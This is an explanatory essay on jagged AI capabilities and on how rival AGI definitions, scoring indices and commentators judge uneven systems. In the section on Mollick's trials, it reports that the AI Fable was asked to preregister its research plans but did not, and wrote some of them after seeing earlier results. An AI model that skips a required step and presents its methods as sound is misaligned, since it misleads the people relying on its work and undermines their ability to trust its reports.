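Toner expects AI to stay uneven for some time, because tasks will keep differing in how easily people can check the results and supply the context. Tasks also differ in whether someone is trying to make the AI fail. An army has to expect an enemy to try to trick its AI, while a scientist's colleagues want the AI to succeed. Toner accepts that AI may eventually be better than people at most or all things, and that it may be very disruptive before then. Toner compares the unevenness to hot and cold fluid mixing, where hot and cold swirls can persist for a long time before the temperature evens out.

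Many people Toner talks to expect the unevenness to disappear sooner. Some expect AI that can do everything a remote worker does. Others think AI will take over AI research and then fix its remaining weaknesses. Cotra raises the possibility that training on games, code and simulations, where data are easy to obtain, will produce systems that also handle messier tasks. Narayanan agrees that such a result would be strong evidence against a speed limit.

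Some gaps have closed quickly. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up. Other gaps close when a model gets a tool. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives the example of the seventh digit of 23/145, which ChatGPT would once have guessed and now leaves to a program that can do arithmetic. But software can score both arithmetic and the games in ARC-AGI-3, so these cases are weak evidence about abilities that software can't score.

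The experiment by Yin and colleagues comes closer to testing Cotra's idea. Broad training on conversation carried over well to mathematics, but training on checkable mathematics carried over only partly to conversation. The second result is the relevant one if AI is to learn messy tasks from tidy ones. The models were small and the tasks were short, so larger systems may do better.

AI that improves itself would face the same difficulty, because it would have to find out where it was weak and whether a change had helped. In programming, it could run thousands of tests an hour. For songs, it would need listeners, and a faster computer would not shorten a month of listening. It could train a model to predict what listeners would do, but someone would still have to compare its predictions with what real people did.

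Automated research should therefore close gaps in data and targets much faster than gaps that depend on slow human reactions. This supports Toner's view that unevenness will last a while, but it is weak evidence that any particular weakness will last. A useful test for music would start with AI and human songs that listeners liked equally on first hearing. If people still played both sets equally often a year later, immediate liking would be a good enough reward for training, and the time people take to grow attached to a song would no longer be much of an obstacle.

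## How definitions of AGI treat an uneven profile

If AI stays uneven for years, whether a system counts as AGI will depend on how a definition treats the system's weak areas. An uneven system may meet one definition years before another. Toner points out that the choice of definition would matter little if AI had advanced smoothly, say from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate, because a system would have met all the usual definitions at about the same time.

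Some definitions require human-level performance in every ability, and others only in most. Researchers have also proposed judging a system by its average performance across abilities or by its weakest ability. The AI researcher François Chollet looks at how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than at the skills it already has.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose a definition covers ten equally important domains, and 100 is human level in each. System A scores 100 in eight domains and 0 in the other two. System B scores 80 in all ten.

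| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Human level in every domain | Fails | Fails |
| Human level in most domains | Passes (eight of ten) | Fails (none of ten) |
| Average score | 80 | 80 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 80 |

Whether B fails the "most domains" rule depends on the passing score. If it were 75, B would pass in every domain, while A would still pass in only eight.

The scores alone don't show which system is more useful. If A's zeros are in memory and planning, it can't finish a project that takes a week, but most employers would prefer A if its zeros are in music and drawing. A rule for combining scores is therefore useful only if the domains are well chosen.

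### Every ability, or most paid work

Hassabis has one of the strictest definitions. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he said AGI must show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". In science, that includes inventing a theory as original as general relativity. In art, it means creating a new genre, as Picasso or Mozart did, and not just "a pastiche of what's known". He also requires physical skill, such as an athlete's control of the body. A and B both fail this definition, as would a system that was perfect at everything except sport.

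OpenAI's 2018 charter is more lenient about weak areas, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could therefore qualify even if it were very bad at a large minority of jobs. But OpenAI does not specify whether "most" refers to the number of jobs, the hours people work or the money they earn. If A's eight strong domains accounted for only 40 per cent of wages, A would meet the definition when measured by number of domains but not when measured by wages.

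OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which gives no rule for combining strengths and weaknesses. In April 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less weight on AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### An average over ten abilities

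*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed scoring method. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on how people's test scores vary together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as memory, and those into narrower ones, such as remembering a story. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

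Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence into ten domains worth 10 per cent each, so a system that matches a well-educated adult in all ten scores 100 per cent. They weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, but they accept that other weights would be reasonable.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
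| Reading and writing | Write a paragraph on the benefits of exercise | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
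| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain has several parts with their own weights. In auditory processing, for example, speech recognition is worth 4 points and the quality of the system's voice is worth 3. Rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart are worth 1 each. GPT-5 scored 4 for speech recognition, 2 for its voice and 0 for the rest, a total of 6 out of 10.

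People do the grading, using the task descriptions and the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on a fixed set of questions, but two careful graders could reach different totals.

The method also separates abilities that look alike in use. A chatbot can seem to remember a long project because its user has pasted all the files into the conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a large working memory compensates for missing long-term storage. The workaround takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Results on short tasks alone would not show that the system lacks long-term storage.

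On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there is no comparable total for the models of 2026. That year's mathematical proofs would not have raised the total, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. The test covers only what a well-educated adult might know, so a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10 points as one that is reliable at calculus. Better results on unfamiliar puzzles could add at most the 3 points that GPT-5 missed in on-the-spot reasoning. The biggest possible gain was in long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10.

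### Replacing the average

An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, even crippling ones. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a system that scores 90 per cent overall but zero on long-term memory storage. Such a system would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the average with a family of means:

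Mₚ = [ (1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ ]^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score in domain i, n is the number of domains, and p sets how far a strong domain can make up for a weak one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As p approaches negative infinity, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's index is the average of Mₚ as p runs from −1 to 1.

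The table gives Fourati's results for the two OpenAI models, along with the same calculation for Systems A and B. (Fourati uses a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point more than in the table of domains.)

| | Average | Geometric mean | Fourati's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 24 |
| System A | 80 | 6 | 28 |
| System B | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The index gives A and B very different scores, as intended. The amnesiac system would also drop sharply, from an average of 90 to an index of about 38, if it scored 100 in nine domains and 0 in memory storage.

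The exact figures are less reliable than the ranking. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's 16 depends on the number chosen. Replacing the zero with 1 per cent would raise the geometric mean to 39, although a memory score of 1 is not noticeably different from a score of 0. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's 24 is closer than its average to its ARC-AGI-2 puzzle results, which were between about 10 and 18 per cent. That is weak support, because the puzzles test only some of the ten domains and there is no reason to expect the two scales to agree.

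The index shows how valuable it can be to fix the worst weakness. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent on memory storage instead of 0, with all other scores unchanged. The average would rise by only 3 points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

A penalty for weak areas also depends on how finely an index divides abilities. GPT-5 scores 60 per cent in auditory processing, so its zeros in rhythm and musical judgement hardly affect an index calculated from ten domains. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to the parts of that domain, the domain's score falls from 60 per cent to almost zero. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, which requires a system's worst result in each family of abilities to reach a threshold. Under that rule, being unable to tell which of two notes is higher could stop a system from qualifying, even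 if it transcribed speech perfectly.

### A minimum level across abilities

Google DeepMind researchers have moved towards a minimum too. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, treat AGI as a series of levels:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
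| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every person |

"Levels of AGI" compares systems with "skilled adults", meaning people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. A general system earns a level by performing at that level on "most" cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some of them. In 2023 the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI because they were Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not at most.

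The word "most" leaves A's status unclear. If it means a bare majority, A qualifies, because it reaches human level in eight domains out of ten. But in a footnote, the researchers expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100. They give 90 per cent as an example of a possible rule, which A would fail. They don't require every task because individual people are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent.

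By January 2026 the emphasis had changed. In their paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues describe AGI as "the floor of a system's general capabilities", with spikes rising above it. If the floor means the lowest score in any domain, A does not reach Emerging, and B's level depends on which percentile a score of 80 corresponds to. However, they don't withdraw the earlier allowance for a few failures, and they still refer to "general" capabilities, so the floor may exclude odd, specialised weaknesses. Someone would then still have to decide which weaknesses to exclude.

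In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality, based on how many different tasks a system masters. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the DeepMind framework allows only two kinds of system, narrow and general. Five levels would describe A better than a pass or a fail does, since A is plainly broader than a chess program but has two large gaps.

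Burnell and colleagues also avoid an average, reporting a separate percentile for each of their ten faculties. They describe a system above the human median in all ten as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the people in the sample. This description understates how demanding the standard is, because some people who beat the median in one faculty fall below it in another. If scores follow a bell curve and each pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, roughly what psychologists find between mental tests, only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten.

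### Learning instead of existing skill

Chollet objects to defining AGI by any list of skills. His formal definition of intelligence concerns how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, follows Chollet in defining AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans".

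ARC Prize calls OpenAI's definition of AGI a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence", because with enough training data, developers can "buy" a high level of skill at almost any task. If one system plays a new card game well after ten games and another needs ten million, they may end up with the same score, but most people would call the first more intelligent.

The scores of A and B are therefore not enough to judge either system under this definition. A might learn its two missing skills in an afternoon, and B might have needed a million examples to reach 80 in each domain. An uneven profile counts against a system only if it has had a fair chance to learn the skills it lacks.

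Learning efficiency is hard to measure because people and models start with different experience. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), Chollet describes the ARC tests as measuring whether systems can infer rules, explore unfamiliar environments and pick up new skills "as humans do". GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, so on that test it learned efficiently. But it had read more text than anyone could in a lifetime, while the human testers had decades of experience with physical objects. Deciding how much each kind of experience should count is a matter of judgement, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 cover only a small part of what people learn.

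### An AI that makes discoveries but cannot move listeners

Imagine an AI that regularly makes important scientific discoveries and writes competent songs, but whose songs never move listeners as a great artist's do. Otherwise it is as good as people at everything. Whether it qualifies depends on the definition:

| Standard for AGI | Do discoveries count? | Does music count? | Does this AI qualify? |
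|---|---|---|---|
| Every human ability | Yes, including new theories | Yes, including new genres | No |
| Most paid work | Yes, as research jobs | Yes, as music jobs | Yes |
| Average of ten abilities | No extra credit | 2 points, for rhythm and judgement | Yes |
| Minimum level | Probably | Possibly, as creativity | Depends on the tasks and level |
| Learning efficiency | Only as evidence of learning | Only as a skill to learn | Yes, if it learns as efficiently as people |

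Even under Hassabis's definition, the artistic standard is originality, which is not directly about moving an audience. A singer who makes thousands of people cry with a ballad in a familiar style has not created a new genre. Hassabis refers to the artists people admire, so a new genre that moved no one would presumably not meet his standard either. But an AI's songs could match human songs in every blind listening test and still fail to meet it.

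Under OpenAI's definition, music counts to the extent that people pay for it. Some paid music is functional, such as background music for a video, and an AI could make it without moving anyone deeply. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues warn that artistic creativity may have no well-defined economic value, although books and films capture some of it. If people pay less for a song because they know AI made it, the same musical skill produces less valuable work. But music is a small part of the economy, so this would rarely decide whether a system does most economically valuable work.

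The scoring by Hendrycks and colleagues is the clearest case of leaving out artistic effect. Their music tasks include repeating a rhythm, saying which of two notes is higher and finding the part of a tune that sounds wrong. These test whether a system can hear music properly, and none requires it to compose. A system with no sense of rhythm or melody could still score 98 per cent, and one that wrote deeply moving songs would get no credit for them. Writing is likewise scored on clarity, organisation and sentence structure, not on whether a story affects its readers. This suits a definition based on a well-educated adult, because most such adults can't write a moving song.

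Burnell and colleagues treat science and art less equally. Their list of abilities includes "knowledge discovery", which covers new hypotheses, experiments and solutions to scientific questions, but leaves out creativity, partly because quality is subjective. The list does include persuasion, defined as the ability to influence people's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion also depends on the audience, so depending on the audience can't by itself be a reason to exclude the ability to move people with a song.

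The 2023 levels framework leaves the most room for music. It calls for tests based on tasks that people value, including for artistic reasons, and lists creativity among the abilities to measure. It also judges what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AI could get credit for writing a sad song without feeling grief. The framework sets aside social obstacles to using a system, so a fair test would probably hide who made the songs to keep a listener's dislike of AI from counting as a lack of skill.

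The level matters as much as the task. To be Competent at songwriting, a system would have to match the median person who has the skill, and the imagined AI's competent songs might meet that standard. To be a Virtuoso, it would have to match the top 1 per cent. A system at that level may still fall short of a great artist, since the top 1 per cent of a million songwriters is 10,000 people.

Very few people could meet either the scientific or the artistic standard. Kantrowitz suggested to Hassabis that an AI with all the abilities on his list would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, arguing that the human brain must be capable of such work because individuals such as Einstein had come up with new theories. Such examples show that each ability is humanly possible, but not that anyone has had them all. Einstein, for instance, did not found a genre of music. Hendrycks and colleagues reject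 this kind of standard for AGI and compare a system with one well-educated person, not with the combined abilities of many people.

Both comparisons can be useful. Hassabis's standard tests whether AI can do everything that human minds have done, while a standard based on one person tests whether AI is as broadly capable as somebody we already call intelligent. Under the second standard, an inability to write great songs should not count against AI any more than it does against a good physicist.

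## Whether an uneven system counts as AGI

Of the people who apply these standards to the AI systems of 2026, some think AGI has arrived, some think it is close, and some think important abilities are still missing. Others think the question is no longer useful. Most of them know about the same successes and failures, so much of the dispute is over how much a failure should count.

### The case that AGI is already here

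The best-known argument that AGI has arrived comes from Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Nature comment article by four researchers in philosophy, linguistics and data science. They start by assuming that individual people have general intelligence, even though no one is perfect or can do everything. People have breadth, meaning abilities in many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. The researchers argue that we credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, so we should accept the same kind of evidence from machines.

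Erika Johnson, writing for the researchers' university, describes three tiers of such evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a test in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent creative work. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues thought the best models had reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third, because few people reach it. With the proofs of autumn 2026, AI has a claim to part of the third tier.

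On this view, a gap in one domain matters little. An octopus can control its eight arms independently, and nobody thinks people are less intelligent because they can't. Critics who say AGI must do almost everything "a human" can do also have to say which human they mean. *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* (Duraisamy, 2026) repeats the Nature article's warning that no individual would pass if "a human" meant a composite of every expert. Duraisamy once dismissed AGI as a distraction but now thinks it is here in a jagged form.

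Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared that year's chatbots with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run many kinds of program. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate.

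Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, he adds that developers can often game benchmarks. In a longer paper, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, he and two colleagues accept that models have solved some open problems in mathematics but deny that this shows general intelligence. Jaggedness strengthens the objection. If a model can win an olympiad medal and still advise someone whose car needs repair to walk to the garage, the medal is weak evidence of how the model will handle everyday requests.

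Chen and colleagues can reply that they rely on many kinds of evidence and that exams are imperfect for people too. An open problem also has no answer key to memorise. But proofs are evidence of mathematical ability, and to answer Marcus's objection a system would have to succeed at varied, messy tasks that no benchmark covers.

Philosophers raised two more objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin pointed out that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. We can infer intelligence from other people's behaviour because we know they produce it in much the way we do, whereas we know that an AI system came about very differently. The look-up table example shows that behaviour can't define intelligence, but it is a less convincing reason to doubt real systems, since nobody could have filled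 in the table's entry for a proof that nobody had found.

Daniel Story's objection bears more directly on uneven systems. Chen and colleagues begin by defining AGI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Later they reject the requirement to control a body as biased towards humans, although their own definition uses humans as the standard. Every gap counts against a system under "almost all", whereas a system with several gaps can still qualify under "breadth and depth". Their conclusion depends on the second standard, so they would have to argue that it is what people mean by AGI.

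### The case that AGI is nearly here

Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who co-wrote the consultants paper, tried the kind of messy tasks needed to address Marcus's objection. In One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. This definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. In November 2026, he gave Claude Fable 5.2 a series of challenges and concluded that it was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

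In one trial, he asked Fable to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. Fable studied the code of the keyboard's two apps to learn how to use its lights and controls, then wrote six games that worked the first time.

He also told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take him no more than 20 minutes a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had given him the plan at the end of a semester. Fable put the chance of success at 20 to 40 per cent. Mollick stopped before launch because some of the infrastructure it needed didn't exist and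 he worried about taking customers' money, so the trial didn't test whether Fable could run the business it had planned.

The third task was to recreate a literature course with 6,000 pages of reading that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. Mollick wanted it to be fun. Fable researched all 35 major works on the list, and neither he nor other AI systems could find any major errors, but its first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, it made a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also confidently explained the rhythm of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but found none of them itself.

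Finally, Mollick asked for original research in entrepreneurship. Fable found that registrations of new companies rose by about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17 per cent when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity didn't show comparable changes, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little. Mollick thought the first draft was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But he had asked Fable to preregister its plans (publish them before seeing the results), and it didn't do so and wrote some of them after earlier results were available. The paper was also 182 pages long because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

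These trials are better evidence of flexibility than another benchmark would be, because the tasks were varied and unusual. But Mollick chose the tasks, knew that an AI had done the work, and had no human experts do the same tasks for comparison. A few successes can't show how Fable compares with most experts at most tasks.

The gaps may also be more serious than "almost" implies. People hire experts partly so that they don't have to check everything, and an AI that can't tell when its work is dull or bloated needs supervision on nearly every task. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a similar failure in chess, where Claude Code kept proposing invalid positions even though it had already loaded software that could have checked them. Competent adults, by contrast, usually find ways around their weaknesses, for example by studying harder after a bad mark.

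A supporter of Mollick's view could reply that a second AI can notice the first one's faults. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. The entrepreneurship paper only partly supports this. AI critics found real faults in it, but the revisions made it longer and more convoluted, and no agent had the judgement to stop the process.

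The label "jagged AGI" also covers systems of very different ability. Mollick had already applied it in April 2025 to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, and Fable 5.2 is far more capable than either. The label therefore describes how uneven a system's abilities are more than how close the system is to AGI.

### The case that AGI is not here yet

Hassabis, who wants AGI to have every human cognitive ability, thinks an uneven system shouldn't count as AGI. At the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, he said that today's models win olympiad medals but sometimes make mistakes in elementary mathematics when a question is worded a certain way. "A truly general intelligent system shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness," he said, according to Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. He also said that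 models are weak at long-term planning and don't keep learning from experience, because developers freeze them after training.

Taken literally, a ban on jaggedness would exclude an AI that was better than every expert at everything, but only slightly better at drawing and enormously better at algebra. It would be strange to say that such an AI lacked general intelligence. Hassabis seems to mean something narrower. Das reports in *Modern systems good but inconsistent* that when the interviewer asked whether people are jagged too, Hassabis replied that "humans are not jagged in that way". He said that an expert does not make mistakes on trivial problems and always finds a way to work through them.

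Some researchers think human intelligence may be uneven too. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that human abilities are adapted to a narrow range of tasks, so people don't meet any formal standard of generality either. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that if human intelligence is mostly brittle expertise in separate domains, an AI made of millions of specialised modules should also count as generally intelligent.

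These arguments show that people have gaps between domains. Hassabis can accept that, because his point concerns failures within a domain. A chess master may be bad at physics but doesn't forget how a knight moves. Experts do make careless mistakes, so "always" is too strong, but we can normally trust someone who solves a hard problem to solve an easier version. An AI for which this doesn't hold is harder to rely on than a person with the same average score.

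The evidence on whether the best models still break this requirement has changed since February. Mollick found in November that Fable's jaggedness no longer involved simple errors or hallucinations. If that holds for other users, Hassabis's example from elementary mathematics is out of date, but his demands for continual learning and long-term planning don't depend on it.

Hassabis now expects AGI sooner but has not relaxed his standard for it. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes an October interview in which he still required the full range of human cognition and, above all, original thought. A less demanding standard can lead to the same verdict. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires only the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, yet in June it still described models as "not yet general enough". Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of the field, told Musser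 that GPT-6 Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and lacked a creative spark.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd explains why the human level might deserve its own name. An AI with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool that makes workers more productive, but one that can do almost everything a person can could work independently, which would be more like adding people to the workforce. Todd wrote when Claude Opus 4.6 was a leading model, and some of the weaknesses he lists have since shrunk. He mentions simple web navigation, but in September OpenAI demonstrated Astra booking a tennis court online. Another weakness he lists is managing a project for more than a few days, which Mollick's business trial would have tested if he had let it run.

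### The case for dropping the question

Two days after Hassabis spoke, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the same summit that AGI was becoming "meaningless" as a goal. In Das's *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*, Bengio argues that there may be no AGI moment if AI stays jagged. Systems could be very weak in some ways yet dangerous in the wrong hands because of what they do well. He therefore wants scientists to evaluate particular capabilities and risks.

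Bengio had co-written the ten-domain definition with Hendrycks and others four months earlier. The two positions are compatible, because a profile can track progress even if there is no single day when everything changes. A system could become dangerous at a score of 60 per cent and still be useless for long projects at 90 per cent.

Toner argues more broadly against the term AGI, which she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The differences between those ideas didn't matter when AI could do only one task at a time. But current systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so two people can use "AGI" to mean entirely different things. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was already general in a way that earlier AI wasn't.

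Toner wants people who expect a turning point to name the event that would cause it. Her examples include:

- AI that fully automates AI research, which could make progress much faster
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause permanent job losses
- AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration

One system could reach the first of these long before the others.

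OpenAI's use of the word supports her complaint. Its charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but its 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly used a profit of at least $100 billion (Tech Trenches, *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*). In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would no longer depend on its technological progress. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When they asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Days earlier, Altman had called it "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. The launch materials reported high scores in mathematics, puzzles and hacking, but left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of tasks from 44 occupations.

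Morris and colleagues had already argued for keeping the term AGI as a name for the floor of a system's general capabilities, even though they think AI will probably stay jagged. A system that is brilliant at mathematics may have little effect on society if it lacks the memory or planning ability to carry anything out. Complex attacks also require several skills at once, so a rise in the floor can signal danger that a list of the system's strongest skills would miss. They still accept Bengio's main point, because they expect that very jagged systems could transform society long before the floor reaches human level.

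Toner could accept all of this and still stop using "AGI", because "capability floor" is more specific. Someone would have to decide which abilities the floor includes and how to test them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that DeepMind's levels of AGI have no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing benchmarks, and that those decisions remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the levels. A company could therefore influence when its own systems pass.

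Some of Toner's replacements are vague too. "As adaptable as people" doesn't specify which people, or what the system must adapt to. Automated AI research is easier to define. Todd suggests asking whether progress would slow more if a company stopped using its AI or if it dismissed all its human researchers, a question that can be answered without agreeing on what to call the system.

### A brilliant person with a severe deficit

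Musser notes that people who lose the ability to speak or understand words can sometimes still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. A brain injury might similarly leave a superb mathematician unable to form new memories, but most of us would still say that the mathematician is generally intelligent. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks the same reasoning applies to LLMs, whose failure to recall earlier conversations resembles a human memory disorder.

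This case supports Chen and colleagues, because the mathematician's breadth and depth are largely intact despite a severe gap. Hassabis would have to decide which of his requirements matters more. The mathematician lacks an important human capability, so a definition that requires every such capability would exclude her. But she isn't jagged in the way he objects to, because she doesn't fail at easy versions of problems she can solve.

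Mollick's definition also excludes the mathematician, but only because nobody matches most experts at most computer tasks. It measures how much work a system could take over, and a person can be intelligent without meeting it. For Toner, the useful question would be what the mathematician can do with suitable support.

The comparison with AI is limited because we assume things about the mathematician beyond her test scores, such as that she knows her memory is poor and keeps a notebook. Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of similar workarounds in AI. It seems fairer to judge both the mathematician and the AI by whether their workarounds hold up over weeks of work. An AI that can't tell what it has forgotten is worse off than the mathematician, even if their memory scores are the same.

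### A supreme scientist that leaves listeners cold

A more extreme version of the imagined AI whose songs never move listeners would surpass every scientist, including at choosing research questions, and be at least competent at everything else. Chen and colleagues would still count it as AGI, because creative work is only one of many domains. Mollick's definition would also include it, because writing songs is one task among thousands.

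Hassabis's answer depends on why listeners feel nothing. If the songs move them when they believe a person wrote them, and they lose interest on learning that an AI did, the AI may have all the musical ability he requires. Todd sets aside tasks whose value comes largely from a human doing them, including some kinds of art. If listeners feel nothing even in blind tests, the AI can't do something that some people can, so it fails a standard that requires every human capability.

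For Bengio and Toner, the AI's inability to write good songs would be a distraction. An AI better than all scientists could presumably automate AI research, which is one of Toner's milestones, and it could also design weapons. It would be a serious mistake to wait until it could write good songs before treating it as a turning point.

In *On Jaggedness*, Coey offers a helpful way to decide when a gap in an AI's abilities matters. The best result counts most in research, while the worst counts most where one error could cause irreversible harm. By this test, the AI's weak songwriting matters little, because it has no bearing on the AI's proofs and a dull song harms nobody.

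An AI's bad songs would matter more if they were a symptom of a broader problem. Morris and colleagues worry about a "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman skill in a narrow area but lacks the common sense to use it safely. An AI that couldn't move listeners because it misunderstood what people care about might also misjudge what they would accept in a medical trial. But many considerate scientists write bad songs, so the songs alone would be weak evidence. Testing how well the AI predicts people's reactions would be more direct.

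### Which disagreements are about facts

One way to sort these disputes is to ask which would remain if everyone had a complete record of what a system can and cannot do. Those that remain are about words or values.

| Dispute | About | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Does Fable 5.2 miss its own faults more often than experts do? | Facts | Giving both the same tasks and hiding who did the work |
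| Do models fail easy versions of problems they can solve? | Facts | Rewording and simplifying those problems |
| Should we compare AI with one person or with the best in every field? | Words | Saying which comparison we mean |
| Does intelligence depend on how a system works as well as on what it does? | Mostly words | Separate terms for ability and mechanism |
| Would filling the last gaps change society suddenly? | Facts | Tracking the effects of AI as gaps close |

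Chen and colleagues and Hassabis disagree mostly about what "AGI" means. In February, both sides knew that models could win olympiad medals and still make strange mistakes, so another example of either would hardly have changed their views. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply to the Nature article, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of abilities and says that AI can have it in one sense and lack it in another.

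Mollick and Hassabis disagree less than their labels suggest. Both see weaknesses in judgement and creativity, and they differ partly on whether the definition of AGI should include abilities as demanding as founding a new theory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds the same mixture of disagreements among forecasters, who differ on whether current methods will keep improving and whether they are heading towards AGI at all.

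Whether people call uneven systems AGI can still affect what they do. Todd worries that if people say AGI is already here, they will conclude that it was no great event and fail to prepare for much stronger systems. Bengio worries that people waiting for an AGI moment will overlook dangerous abilities that uneven systems already have. They could both be right, since Todd is worried about future systems and Bengio about those already in use.

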